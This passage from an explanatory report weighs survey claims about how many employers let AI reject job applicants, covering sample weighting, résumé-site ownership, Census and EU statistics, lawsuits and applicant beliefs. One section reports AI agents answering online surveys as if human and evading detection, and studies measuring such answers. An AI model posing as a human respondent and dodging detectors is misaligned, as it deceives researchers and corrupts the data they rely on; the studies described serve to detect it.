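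A large survey of honest managers can also misstate the share of companies that let AI reject applicants, because large companies have more managers who could answer. Suppose 90 of 100 companies are small, with one manager each, and nine of these allow it. The other ten are large, with 30 managers each, and six of these allow it. Then 15% of the companies allow it, but 189 of the 390 managers (9 + 6 × 30) work for those companies, so a survey of every manager would give 48%.

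Weighting can correct this. If each manager counts as one divided by the number of managers at the same company, the result is 15% again. To do this, the pollster has to ask how large each company is and weight the responses accordingly. SHRM did not weight its last two surveys, and none of the Pollfish surveys reports weighting by employer size. SHRM found that large employers use AI more than small ones, so the unweighted figures are probably higher than the true shares of companies.

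The 48% figure is still of some use to job seekers. If vacancies were spread across companies the way managers are, 48% of vacancies would be at companies that allow automatic rejection.

### Answers written by AI

Respondents may also get an AI system to answer for them. In 2025 Sean Westwood, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, described an AI agent that answered survey questions like a human and evaded detection. In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) objected that such warnings mix up different threats. A person may ask a chatbot for help with an answer, or give an agent the link to a survey. It is much harder to run agents that maintain accounts on a polling platform and take many surveys unnoticed, and Rothschild and colleagues argue that Westwood had not shown that this could be done. One of them works for the survey platform Prolific. Another used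 to advise Prolific and also co-wrote the 2018 paper on Pollfish's method.

Available measurements suggest that AI answers are still uncommon. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026) reported on a study that was funded by Prolific and led by a Prolific employee. The study flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 survey providers as probably not written by a human. In a test on 249 surveys, its detection tool had correctly distinguished all those completed by AI from those completed by people. Westwood pointed out that outsiders can't check the results because Prolific has not given other researchers access to the tool.

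MTurk was the exception, with about 16% of 400 responses flagged. Many of these probably came from old-fashioned scripts, since they were less consistent than people's answers, while current chatbots did better than people on nearly every measure. MyPerfectResume used MTurk for its 2025 survey of HR professionals, so that survey may contain a larger share of automated answers than its 2026 survey, which used Pollfish.

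Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, measured AI use without an AI detector by comparing the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers with their 712,930 survey and study submissions from December 2022 to February 2026. All the workers used ChatGPT at least weekly. Although 68% had used it for at least one submission, it contributed to only 1% of submissions, and that share did not detectably rise over time. Of the affected submissions, 64% came from 21 workers.

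The 1% may be too low, because about three quarters of the workers also used other AI services, whose records the study didn't have. It may also be too high for Prolific as a whole, because the study left out people who rarely use ChatGPT. In all 60 cases where a worker broke a clear ban on AI and the researchers made a decision on payment, they paid the worker.

About half of the affected submissions involved multiple-choice or other short fixed answers, so the format of the hiring surveys doesn't rule out AI help. But someone rushing through a multiple-choice survey can click at random faster than they can ask a chatbot. Automating the whole process could still be profitable. Pew Research Center calculated that five bots, each completing 200 surveys a day for $1 per survey, would earn $30,000 a month.

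In surveys of employers, human dishonesty is probably still a larger problem than AI-generated answers. In Mercer's data from November 2024, about 1% of answers to an open question looked AI-generated, while 11% were gibberish, empty praise or otherwise off-topic. *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes social networks where people trade advice on getting into paid surveys, and Facebook posts offering MTurk identities for sale. That could change quickly. Andrew Gordon, lead author on the Prolific study, told Retraction Watch in April 2026 that he wouldn't be confident predicting even a couple of months ahead.

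### Who owns the résumé sites

Resume Builder and MyPerfectResume are part of the same business. Resume Builder's *Privacy Policy* (2026) names BOLD LLC, based in Puerto Rico, as the site's operator and includes myperfectresume.com in the same family of websites. According to HR Dive, BOLD lists MyPerfectResume among its brands, alongside Monster, CareerBuilder, Zety and LiveCareer.

The 71% of AI users in Resume Builder's survey and the 89% implied by MyPerfectResume's therefore come from sites that BOLD now operates. BOLD may not have controlled Resume Builder when the site's survey took place in October 2024. Rocket Resume (2026), a competitor suing BOLD, says only that the takeover happened in 2024.

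Resume Genius may be connected to them too. It names Sonaga Tech Limited as its owner and says its team is based in Taiwan. In a lawsuit filed in April 2026, Rocket Resume alleges that BOLD controls Resume Genius through Sonaga Tech. According to BenefitsPRO's *Antitrust suit alleges Monster, CareerBuilder, Resume Genius are all the same company* (2026), Rocket Resume also alleges that BOLD runs more than 20 résumé brands with over 80% of the US market.

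These claims come from a rival, but a public document gives some support for the link. In January 2020, Bold Limited, Sonaga Tech and a third company jointly pledged 31 trademarks, including My Perfect Resume and Resume Genius, to the bank HSBC as security. Unrelated competitors would rarely borrow money together like this, so the companies are probably closely connected, though the document does not prove that BOLD owns Resume Genius.

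BOLD denies acting anticompetitively and has asked the court to dismiss the case. The company called the suit an effort "to twist lawful conduct into an antitrust violation", according to HR Dive. The court could accept that argument without deciding who controls Resume Genius.

| Site | Owner or operator | Share of all companies reported to let AI reject applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Resume Builder | BOLD | 36% |
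| MyPerfectResume | BOLD | 65% |
| Resume Genius | Sonaga Tech, which a rival says BOLD controls | 6%, or 25% including rules set by people |
| ResumeTemplates and Resume.org | Not established | 42% |

ResumeTemplates and Resume.org clearly work together, since they published the same survey. Neither is on Rocket Resume's list of BOLD sites. Their survey closely resembles Resume Builder's. One team may have designed both, or ResumeTemplates may have copied a survey that had attracted a lot of press coverage.

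Resume Builder and MyPerfectResume ran separate surveys, questioning different people 17 months apart. But journalists who cite both as independent confirmation are relying on two sites that share ownership, sell the same products and get their respondents from the same source.

### What the sponsors have to gain

Résumé companies sell products meant to keep software from rejecting applicants. Resume Builder promises on its *About Us* page that its AI tool adds the right keywords so that a résumé "performs well on applicant tracking systems", and that users have a 30% higher chance of getting a job. A two-week trial costs $2.95 and then renews at $23.95 a month. Job seekers who believe that AI rejects people at most companies have more reason to pay for the tool.

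Surveys are also a cheap way for these companies to get into the news. Pollfish advertises prices from $0.95 per completed response, so 1,000 responses could cost as little as $950, although screening questions cost extra. At that price, a company can run surveys on many topics and publish whichever results are most likely to attract attention.

SHRM lobbies on AI rules and promotes its own paid AI credentials in its report on AI in HR. It gains if HR professionals think AI is important and complicated enough to need training, so it has a reason to report high use of AI. It has no obvious reason to prefer a high or low figure for automatic rejection.

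Companies that sell hiring software have more mixed interests. Stories about recruiters overwhelmed by applications help them sell screening tools, but they face legal risk if those tools seem to make the decisions, as the lawsuit against Eightfold shows. It suits them best to report that recruiters can't manage without AI but still decide for themselves. Paylocity reported almost exactly that, and it may well be true, but the company would have had little reason to publish the opposite.

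### Whether the motive shows in the figures

Companies that sell résumé builders published both the highest and the lowest rates of automatic rejection. MyPerfectResume published the highest, at 65%, and Resume Genius and Enhancv published the lowest, at 6% and 8%. This range is hard to explain by a motive to frighten job seekers, which should have produced high rates in all their surveys. It is even harder to explain that way if BOLD does control Resume Genius, because one owner's sites would then have published both 65% and 6%.

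A low figure for automated rejection doesn't prove that a survey's sponsor is disinterested, because a résumé company can profit from a high or a low figure. It can sell keyword help to job seekers who think software rejects most applicants, and more distinctive résumés to those who think people read the applications. Enhancv's finding was also newsworthy because it contradicted a claim that many of its competitors' customers believed.

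The motive is easier to see in how the companies presented their results. Four of them made mistakes or exaggerated in ways that strengthened their headlines. Resume Builder's summary described 36% of companies as a majority, ResumeTemplates' gave 42% as 3 in 4, and MyPerfectResume called high rejection rates common when 14% of employers reported them. Enhancv erred in the other direction, for instance by counting recruiters who had no match scores as disregarding them.

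Carelessness also explains some of this. SHRM did not sell résumés, yet its 2022 press release also left out which organizations its 64% covered. The news sites that repeated the errors gained little from them beyond a better headline. But carelessness alone should have produced some errors that weakened the résumé companies' main claims, and the errors that affect the rejection figures mostly strengthen those claims.

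Motive could also have influenced the questions. A company that hopes for a high figure can leave out an answer such as "AI ranks candidates, but people decide" and still report every percentage accurately. MyPerfectResume and Resume Genius could have offered different answer choices for this reason or by chance.

### What the sponsors publish

Readers could judge this themselves if they could see the questionnaires. In its report, Mercer prints the questions in full, notes which lists appeared in random order, and names the population figures used for weighting. Rothschild and colleagues treat the questionnaire, sampling method and analysis steps as standard disclosures, and criticize another AI study for leaving them out. None of the sponsors that published a figure for automatic rejection has disclosed this much.

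| Survey | Question about rejection | Base of the figure | Who took part |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHRM, 2022 | Only a summary of one answer | Missing from the press release | Random sample of members, with exclusions listed |
| Resume Builder, 2024 | Only a summary of the answers | Not stated | Most conditions listed, but not the required knowledge of hiring |
| ResumeTemplates, 2025 | Two conflicting descriptions | In the text but not the summary | Criteria mentioned but not listed |
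| Enhancv, 2025 | Definitions, but no full list of questions | All 25 recruiters | No explanation of how it found them |
| Resume Genius, 2025 | The four answers | Clear only from adding up the answers | People directly responsible for hiring |
| MyPerfectResume, 2026 | Not published | Not stated | HR employees, with a breakdown by age only |

Commercial sponsorship doesn't prevent disclosure, since HR.com printed the questions in its sponsored report.

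MyPerfectResume could publish its questionnaire at no cost, which would let readers see how it arrived at its 65%. If it also published results by company size, others could estimate the share of companies rather than managers. Finding out how many respondents actually hire people would require a new survey that asks for proof.

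## Checks from official statistics, researchers, regulators and applicants

The US Census Bureau tracks how many businesses use AI for any purpose, including hiring. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported from the Bureau's data that about 25% of US business establishments were using AI in late 2026. If that figure is right, no more than about a quarter of businesses can be using AI in hiring, but the share reported in the résumé companies' surveys ranged from 51% to 79%.

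### The Census Bureau's count

The figure comes from the Business Trends and Outlook Survey. Its sample of about 1.2 million businesses covers nearly all industries except farming, and each business gets the questions once every 12 weeks for a year. From November 2025 to February 2026 the Bureau added extra questions about AI. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 117,000 businesses replied, a response rate of around 10%.

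A 10% response rate is low, and businesses that don't respond may use AI more or less than those that do. But the Bureau chose the businesses itself, which Pollfish's clients cannot do.

The main question was whether, in the last two weeks, "this business use[d] Artificial Intelligence (AI) in any of its business functions" (NC Department of Commerce, *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence*). Nationally, about 18% said yes. Another 10% or 11% did not know, according to Allen's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (2026), a Federal Reserve Board note. Even if all of these respondents worked at businesses that used AI, the total would be below 30%.

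Because of the two-week window, a firm that scored applicants with AI in January but had no vacancy in February would answer no in February, unless it also used AI for something else. The résumé companies set no such limit in their published results, so some of the gap comes from firms that hire only occasionally.

The Census question also covers only AI, so a business whose applicant tracking system rejects everyone who fails a knockout question can correctly answer that it uses no AI. The official figures can therefore contradict a claim about AI in hiring, but not a claim about automatic rejection by software in general.

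### Small firms and large ones

One objection to this comparison is that most businesses are tiny. According to Allen, about 57% of US firms have fewer than five employees, and many of those seldom hire anyone. Resume Builder excluded such firms, and SHRM's surveys miss most of them because they have no HR staff.

But removing the tiny firms, those with four or fewer employees, does not change the official figure much, because they use AI almost as often as the average business. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that 19.8% of all businesses used AI in early May 2026. Among the tiny firms the share was below 20%, and the NC Department of Commerce describes it as close to one in five. If it was 18%, the share among all larger firms was about 22% ((19.8 − 0.57 × 18)/0.43). If none of the tiny firms had used AI, the share among the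 others would have been 46%, still below Resume Builder's 51%.

The largest firms use AI more. The U.S. Census Bureau found that 32% of firms with 100 to 249 employees used it, as did 37% of those with at least 250. So even a survey of only large employers should have found about 37% using AI for any purpose in the spring of 2026, but MyPerfectResume found 73% using it in hiring decisions in March.

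Job seekers may care more about the number of jobs at such firms than the number of firms. Firms with at least 250 employees are 0.9% of all firms but have 56% of the jobs. Bonney and colleagues report in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* that 18% of firms used AI, or 32% when firms are weighted by number of employees. AI could therefore be rejecting applicants at firms with at most 32% of jobs. That is below the shares of companies that reported such rejection to Resume Builder (36%), ResumeTemplates (42%) and MyPerfectResume (65%).

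AI use has grown since then, and so has the maximum share of employers that could be using it in hiring. Lichtenberg reports that more than half of establishments with over 250 employees expect to be using AI within six months. A claim that half of large employers use AI in hiring could therefore become true in 2027, but only if nearly all large employers that use AI also use it in hiring.

### Why the official figure may be too low

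Surveys of executives find much higher use. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) combined four surveys of almost 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, and found that 69% of firms used AI. In the American survey, which the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta ran in November 2025, 78% of employees worked at firms that used AI.

These respondents are harder to dismiss than Pollfish's because the Atlanta Fed recruits them by telephone, confirms their position and company, and does not pay them. Yotzov and colleagues chose this approach because paid online surveys of executives attract impostors, who can make up more than 80% of respondents according to research they cite by Chandler and Paolacci. Yotzov and colleagues also argue that an executive is more likely to know what the firm uses than whoever fills in the Census form.

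Weighting by employment raises the Census Bureau's 18% to 32%, which closes only 14 of the 60 points between it and the 78%. This suggests that most of the gap comes from something else, such as what respondents count as AI, what they know, or which firms reply. Allen, writing a month before the weighted figure came out, thought the gap probably came mainly from differences in sampling and in the unit counted.

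Another Census Bureau survey suggests that the Bureau's count of businesses using AI is too low. About 55% of US workers said in March 2026 that they had used AI on the job for at least one of 11 tasks, according to the Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026). If they are right, firms where at least one worker uses AI must employ at least 55% of workers. But when the Bureau asked businesses whether their workers used AI, the firms that said yes had only 41% of employees. The two surveys differ somewhat, since the survey of workers includes government employees and the self-employed and took place slightly later. Still, many businesses seem not to know, or not to report, that their staff use AI.

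If the businesses underreported their use in the same proportion, the 32% would rise to about 43% (32 × 55/41). The true figure could be even higher, though executives also have reasons to exaggerate. Allen notes that senior leaders may feel pressure to report AI use as a sign of efficiency.

| What the figure covers | Date | Share |
|---|---|---|
| US businesses using AI in any function (Census) | November 2025 to January 2026 | 18% |
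| The same, weighted by employment | November 2025 to January 2026 | 32% |
| US firms with at least 250 employees (Census) | Spring 2026 | 37% |
| US establishments using AI (Census) | Reported December 2026 | 25% |
| US firms using AI, weighted by employment (Atlanta Fed) | November 2025 | 78% |
| Employers using AI in hiring decisions (MyPerfectResume) | March 2026 | 73% |

MyPerfectResume's 73% is consistent with the executives' answers only if about 94% of AI-using employers (73/78) use AI in hiring decisions, but the Census Bureau found that most businesses with AI use it in only a few parts of their work.

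The claim that half to three quarters of employers use AI in hiring is almost certainly false of US businesses in general. The figure is probably too high for larger employers too, but the official count is too uncertain to show by how much.

### Human resources and recruitment

The Census Bureau's extra questions listed 15 business functions, including human resources, but the published summaries give figures for only the most common ones. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that among businesses using AI, 52% used it in sales and marketing, 45% in strategy and business development, and 41% in information technology. Human resources is not among the top three, so its share is at most 41%. This means that at most about 7% of all businesses (41% of the 18% using AI) used it in HR, which includes payroll, benefits and training as well as hiring. If the 41% limit also applied to the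 25% of businesses reported to be using AI in December 2026, the maximum would be about 10% of all businesses.

The Census figure is much lower than the 27% of organizations that SHRM found using AI in recruiting. Both can be roughly right, because SHRM's respondents work at organizations that hire enough people to employ an HR professional, while the Census figure gives a plumber with two employees the same weight as a hospital.

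Another Census question, closer to rejection without human review, covered whether AI had replaced an employee task in the previous six months. According to the NC Department of Commerce, 10.1% of AI-using businesses in the United States said it had, which is about 2% of all businesses (0.101 × 0.179). An employer whose AI rejects applicants whom a recruiter used to reject has replaced such a task. If every respondent counted it that way, AI could have taken over rejection at no more than 2% of businesses.

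Some respondents probably did not see it that way. If a recruiter still handles the vacancy and AI only removes the weakest applications, the firm may well say the AI helps the recruiter. If nobody had time to read those applications before, AI has not taken over anyone's work. The 2% is still a reason not to treat the résumé companies' figures as typical of ordinary businesses.

Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office, reported in *Use of artificial intelligence in enterprises* (2024) that 8% of EU enterprises with at least ten employees used AI in 2021, and that 8% of those used it for "human resources management or recruiting". That is about 0.6% of all enterprises of that size, or one in 160. Eurostat's example of this use was machine learning that prescreens candidates. HR was the least common of the purposes Eurostat listed.

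That survey went to 148,000 enterprises, so chance had little effect on the result. But it predates ChatGPT. The share of EU enterprises using AI rose from 7.7% in 2021 to 20% in 2025, according to data.europa.eu's *Artificial intelligence in Europe*. If 8% of AI users had still used it for HR in 2025, that would have been 1.6% of all enterprises. That share of users may have grown since generative AI made it easy to draft job advertisements. But even if half of all AI users had used it for HR, they would have made up 10% of enterprises.

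Figures for large European enterprises could be closer to those in the American surveys. About 55% of large enterprises use AI, compared with 17% of small ones, according to The Next Web's *Why EU business AI adoption is rising and still not catching up*. There may no longer be statistics on how many use it for recruitment. Ireland's Central Statistics Office listed seven purposes for which Irish enterprises used AI in 2024, including marketing, administration, accounting and logistics, but HR was not among them.

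### Surveys by researchers and the OECD

Academic surveys lack the commercial interest of those run by companies that sell résumé builders, though some use the same kind of respondents. For *AI Skills Improve Job Prospects*, Stephany, Teutloff and Leone (2026) recruited 1,725 people with hiring experience, mostly in Britain and the United States, through Prolific in August and September 2025. They mainly ran an experiment in which participants chose between pairs of invented CVs, but they also asked participants about their own use of software. About 36% reported using AI for HR work at least weekly.

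12% said that an ATS was used for all screening tasks, and 20% said it was used for none. Most employers seem to use software for part of the screening and people for the rest. Even an ATS used for every screening task may not reject anyone itself, since a recruiter can read and reject applications inside it.

The platform screened participants for experience of making hiring decisions, but, as on Pollfish, some may have claimed experience they didn't have. Microsoft's AI Economy Institute funded the work. Microsoft benefits from evidence that AI skills are valuable, but it has no obvious interest in the figures on applicant screening.

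The German study *AI-Augmented Human Resource Management?* (Kalff and Simbeck, 2026) combined interviews and group discussions with a survey of 410 HR professionals. It found that companies use AI in HR mainly to automate repetitive, low-value tasks and save effort. HR managers could disagree about whether sorting a thousand applications is such a task or a serious judgment about people, so the finding fits companies that rank applicants with AI as well as those that only schedule interviews with it.

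*Hidden Workers* (2021), a joint project of Harvard Business School and the consulting firm Accenture, is the best-known study of software that excludes good applicants. Fuller, Raman and colleagues surveyed more than 2,250 executives in the United States, Britain and Germany, along with more than 8,000 people who had no work or wanted more. More than 90% of the employers used recruitment software to initially filter or rank candidates. Because that figure combines filtering with ranking, it doesn't show how many employers let software reject applicants.

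The study's most quoted finding is that 88% of employers agreed their process screens out qualified candidates for highly skilled jobs because those candidates don't match the exact criteria in the job description. For jobs needing less training, 94% agreed. The 88% is sometimes misreported in careers advice as the share of qualified applicants that software rejects. An employer could have agreed with the statement whether it suspected its process of losing one good candidate a year or hundreds.

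According to the statement, the criteria are also more to blame than the software. A recruiter who insists on five years' experience will reject someone with four and a half, whether or not they use an ATS. Software does make the rule easier to apply to everyone, and exceptions for unusual applicants less likely. Nearly half of the employers filtered out people with a gap of more than six months in their work history. If software does this without a person looking, it is rejection based on résumé content. The study is therefore good evidence that employers used blunt filters before ChatGPT existed, but it has no figure for how many of the people filtered out had their applications read first.

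For *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (Milanez, Lemmens and Ruggiu, 2025), the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, surveyed more than 6,000 managers in six countries about software that instructs, monitors or evaluates people who already work for the firm. It found such software at 90% of firms in the United States, an average of 79% in four European countries, and 40% in Japan. Because the survey was not about hiring, the 90% does not support the highest figures for AI in hiring. The survey also counted software without AI. Even a program that records working hours can count, which helps explain why the US figure is so much higher than the 18% of US businesses that the Census Bureau found using AI.

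### What a regulator and a court have seen

Regulators can inspect the software instead of asking managers about it. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, audited companies that develop or supply AI tools for finding, screening and selecting candidates. In *AI tools in recruitment* (2024), it reported making almost 300 recommendations. Some tools let recruiters filter out candidates with certain protected characteristics, and some guessed people's gender or ethnicity from their names.

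The ICO is a regulator and had access to the companies, so its findings are stronger evidence than a vendor's description or a manager's recollection. They show that some products on the market could exclude people before a recruiter read their applications. But the ICO audited suppliers, which took part voluntarily. A supplier may not know which of its customers use a filter, so the audits don't measure the share of employers that do.

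The ICO's guidance also defines a human decision more precisely than most surveys do. Data protection law puts special limits on significant decisions that a machine makes alone, and those limits still apply if an employer adds only a token human step. A person has to be able to weigh the case and change the result. Rejecting a list of low scorers by approving it in bulk, without opening their applications, would probably not count as a human decision.

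In the United States, the most detailed public dispute is *Mobley v. Workday*. Derek Mobley sued Workday in 2023, alleging that its screening tools discriminate by race, age and disability. According to the complaint, employers that use Workday turned down more than 100 of Mobley's applications. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied.

In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin allowed much of the case to continue and treated rejections in the middle of the night as a sign that the process may have been automated. At that stage, a judge assumes that the facts in the complaint are true and decides only whether they would support a claim, so she did not find that AI had rejected Mobley. A knockout question would also produce a rejection email at that hour, because the software applies it as soon as the form arrives.

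In May 2025 Judge Lin let the age discrimination claim against Workday go forward on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over. This was a preliminary decision about who may join the case, and Workday denies that its software makes hiring decisions. The company told the court that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications using its software during the relevant period. That figure covers every kind of rejection made through the software, including candidates whom a manager turned down after interviews and those rejected in bulk when a vacancy closed, although it is sometimes mistaken for a count of rejections by AI.

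The case could still produce evidence that surveys lack. In July 2025 Lin extended it to HiredScore, Workday's grading tool, and ordered Workday to identify the customers that had switched on its AI features. That list would come from the system's own records, so it wouldn't depend on whether a manager knows how the software is set up. It would cover only one vendor's customers, and it wouldn't show what recruiters did with the grades.

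Neither this lawsuit nor the one against Eightfold can show how common a practice is, since people sue over the cases that look worst. If the allegations prove true, they will show that the practice exists at certain employers, which is less informative than a percentage but more reliable than a manager's guess.

### What applicants can tell

Surveys of job seekers produce some of the highest figures. Greenhouse surveyed 2,832 job seekers for an October 2026 report, and 81% of the Americans among them had been rejected without speaking to an interviewer. In CV-Library's British survey, 53% of job seekers believed AI had rejected them before a person saw their application.

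The 81% reflects how many people apply for each job, and would be unsurprising even if AI did not exist. By Greenhouse's own count, about three applications in 100 reach the interview stage, so almost anybody who sends out several will be rejected at least once without an interview, even if a recruiter reads every résumé in full.

CV-Library's 53% is about AI, but it measures a belief. The belief could be roughly correct even if very few employers let AI reject people, because applicants apply to many employers. Suppose that 6% of employers allow it, as in Resume Genius's narrowest figure, and that AI rejects 35% of applicants at those employers, the average implied by MyPerfectResume's ranges. Each application then has a 2.1% chance of being rejected by AI (0.06 × 0.35). Someone who applies to 30 employers has a 47% chance of at least one such rejection (1 − 0.979³⁰), and someone who applies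 to 100 has an 88% chance.

So about half of job seekers could be right that AI has rejected them at some point, while 94% of employers are right that they don't allow it. The calculation assumes that the outcome of each application is independent of the others. But AI may reject some people repeatedly and others never, particularly if many employers use one vendor's model. That would lower the share of people affected without changing the number of rejections.

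Applicants can't tell which rejections those were. Suppose three people apply for the same job on a Monday and get the same template email, word for word, on Thursday. Software rejected the first within a second for a low match score, then held the email for three days. A recruiter read the second application on Wednesday and turned it down. The third was still unopened on Thursday, when the employer filled the vacancy and declined everyone left in the list.

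A rejection that arrives within minutes was not held back, and a recruiter is unlikely to have read the application so fast. But the speed of the rejection doesn't show whether a match score or a knockout question caused it. Applicants may not recognize a knockout question, because it can look like any other item on the form. For example, an applicant with an excellent résumé who honestly answers that they will need a visa may conclude that AI misread the résumé.

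Applicants can learn even less from getting no reply. Enhancv's interviews with recruiters showed that some applications go unread, and the people who sent them get no more explanation than anyone else.

Job seekers' beliefs about whether AI rejected them also depend on what they have read. Many have seen the claim that software rejects 75% of résumés, and people who expect software to reject them will tend to blame it for an ordinary rejection. Asking them in a poll whether AI has ever rejected them suggests that explanation again. Enhancv surveyed 1,066 job seekers in April 2026, which would have given a margin of error of about three percentage points if the sample had been random. A larger or better sample would still measure only what applicants believe, though more precisely.

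Applicants can report more reliably on what they experience directly, such as whether they got a reply, how long it took, and whether a person or an AI system interviewed them. They can also report what the application form asked. Researchers could use those reports to estimate how many employers use eligibility questions, but not what happens to applicants who fail them.

In Britain and the European Union, an applicant can ask the employer whether its decision was fully automated. The answer depends on what the employer counts as human involvement, and the applicant cannot check how closely anyone reviewed the application.
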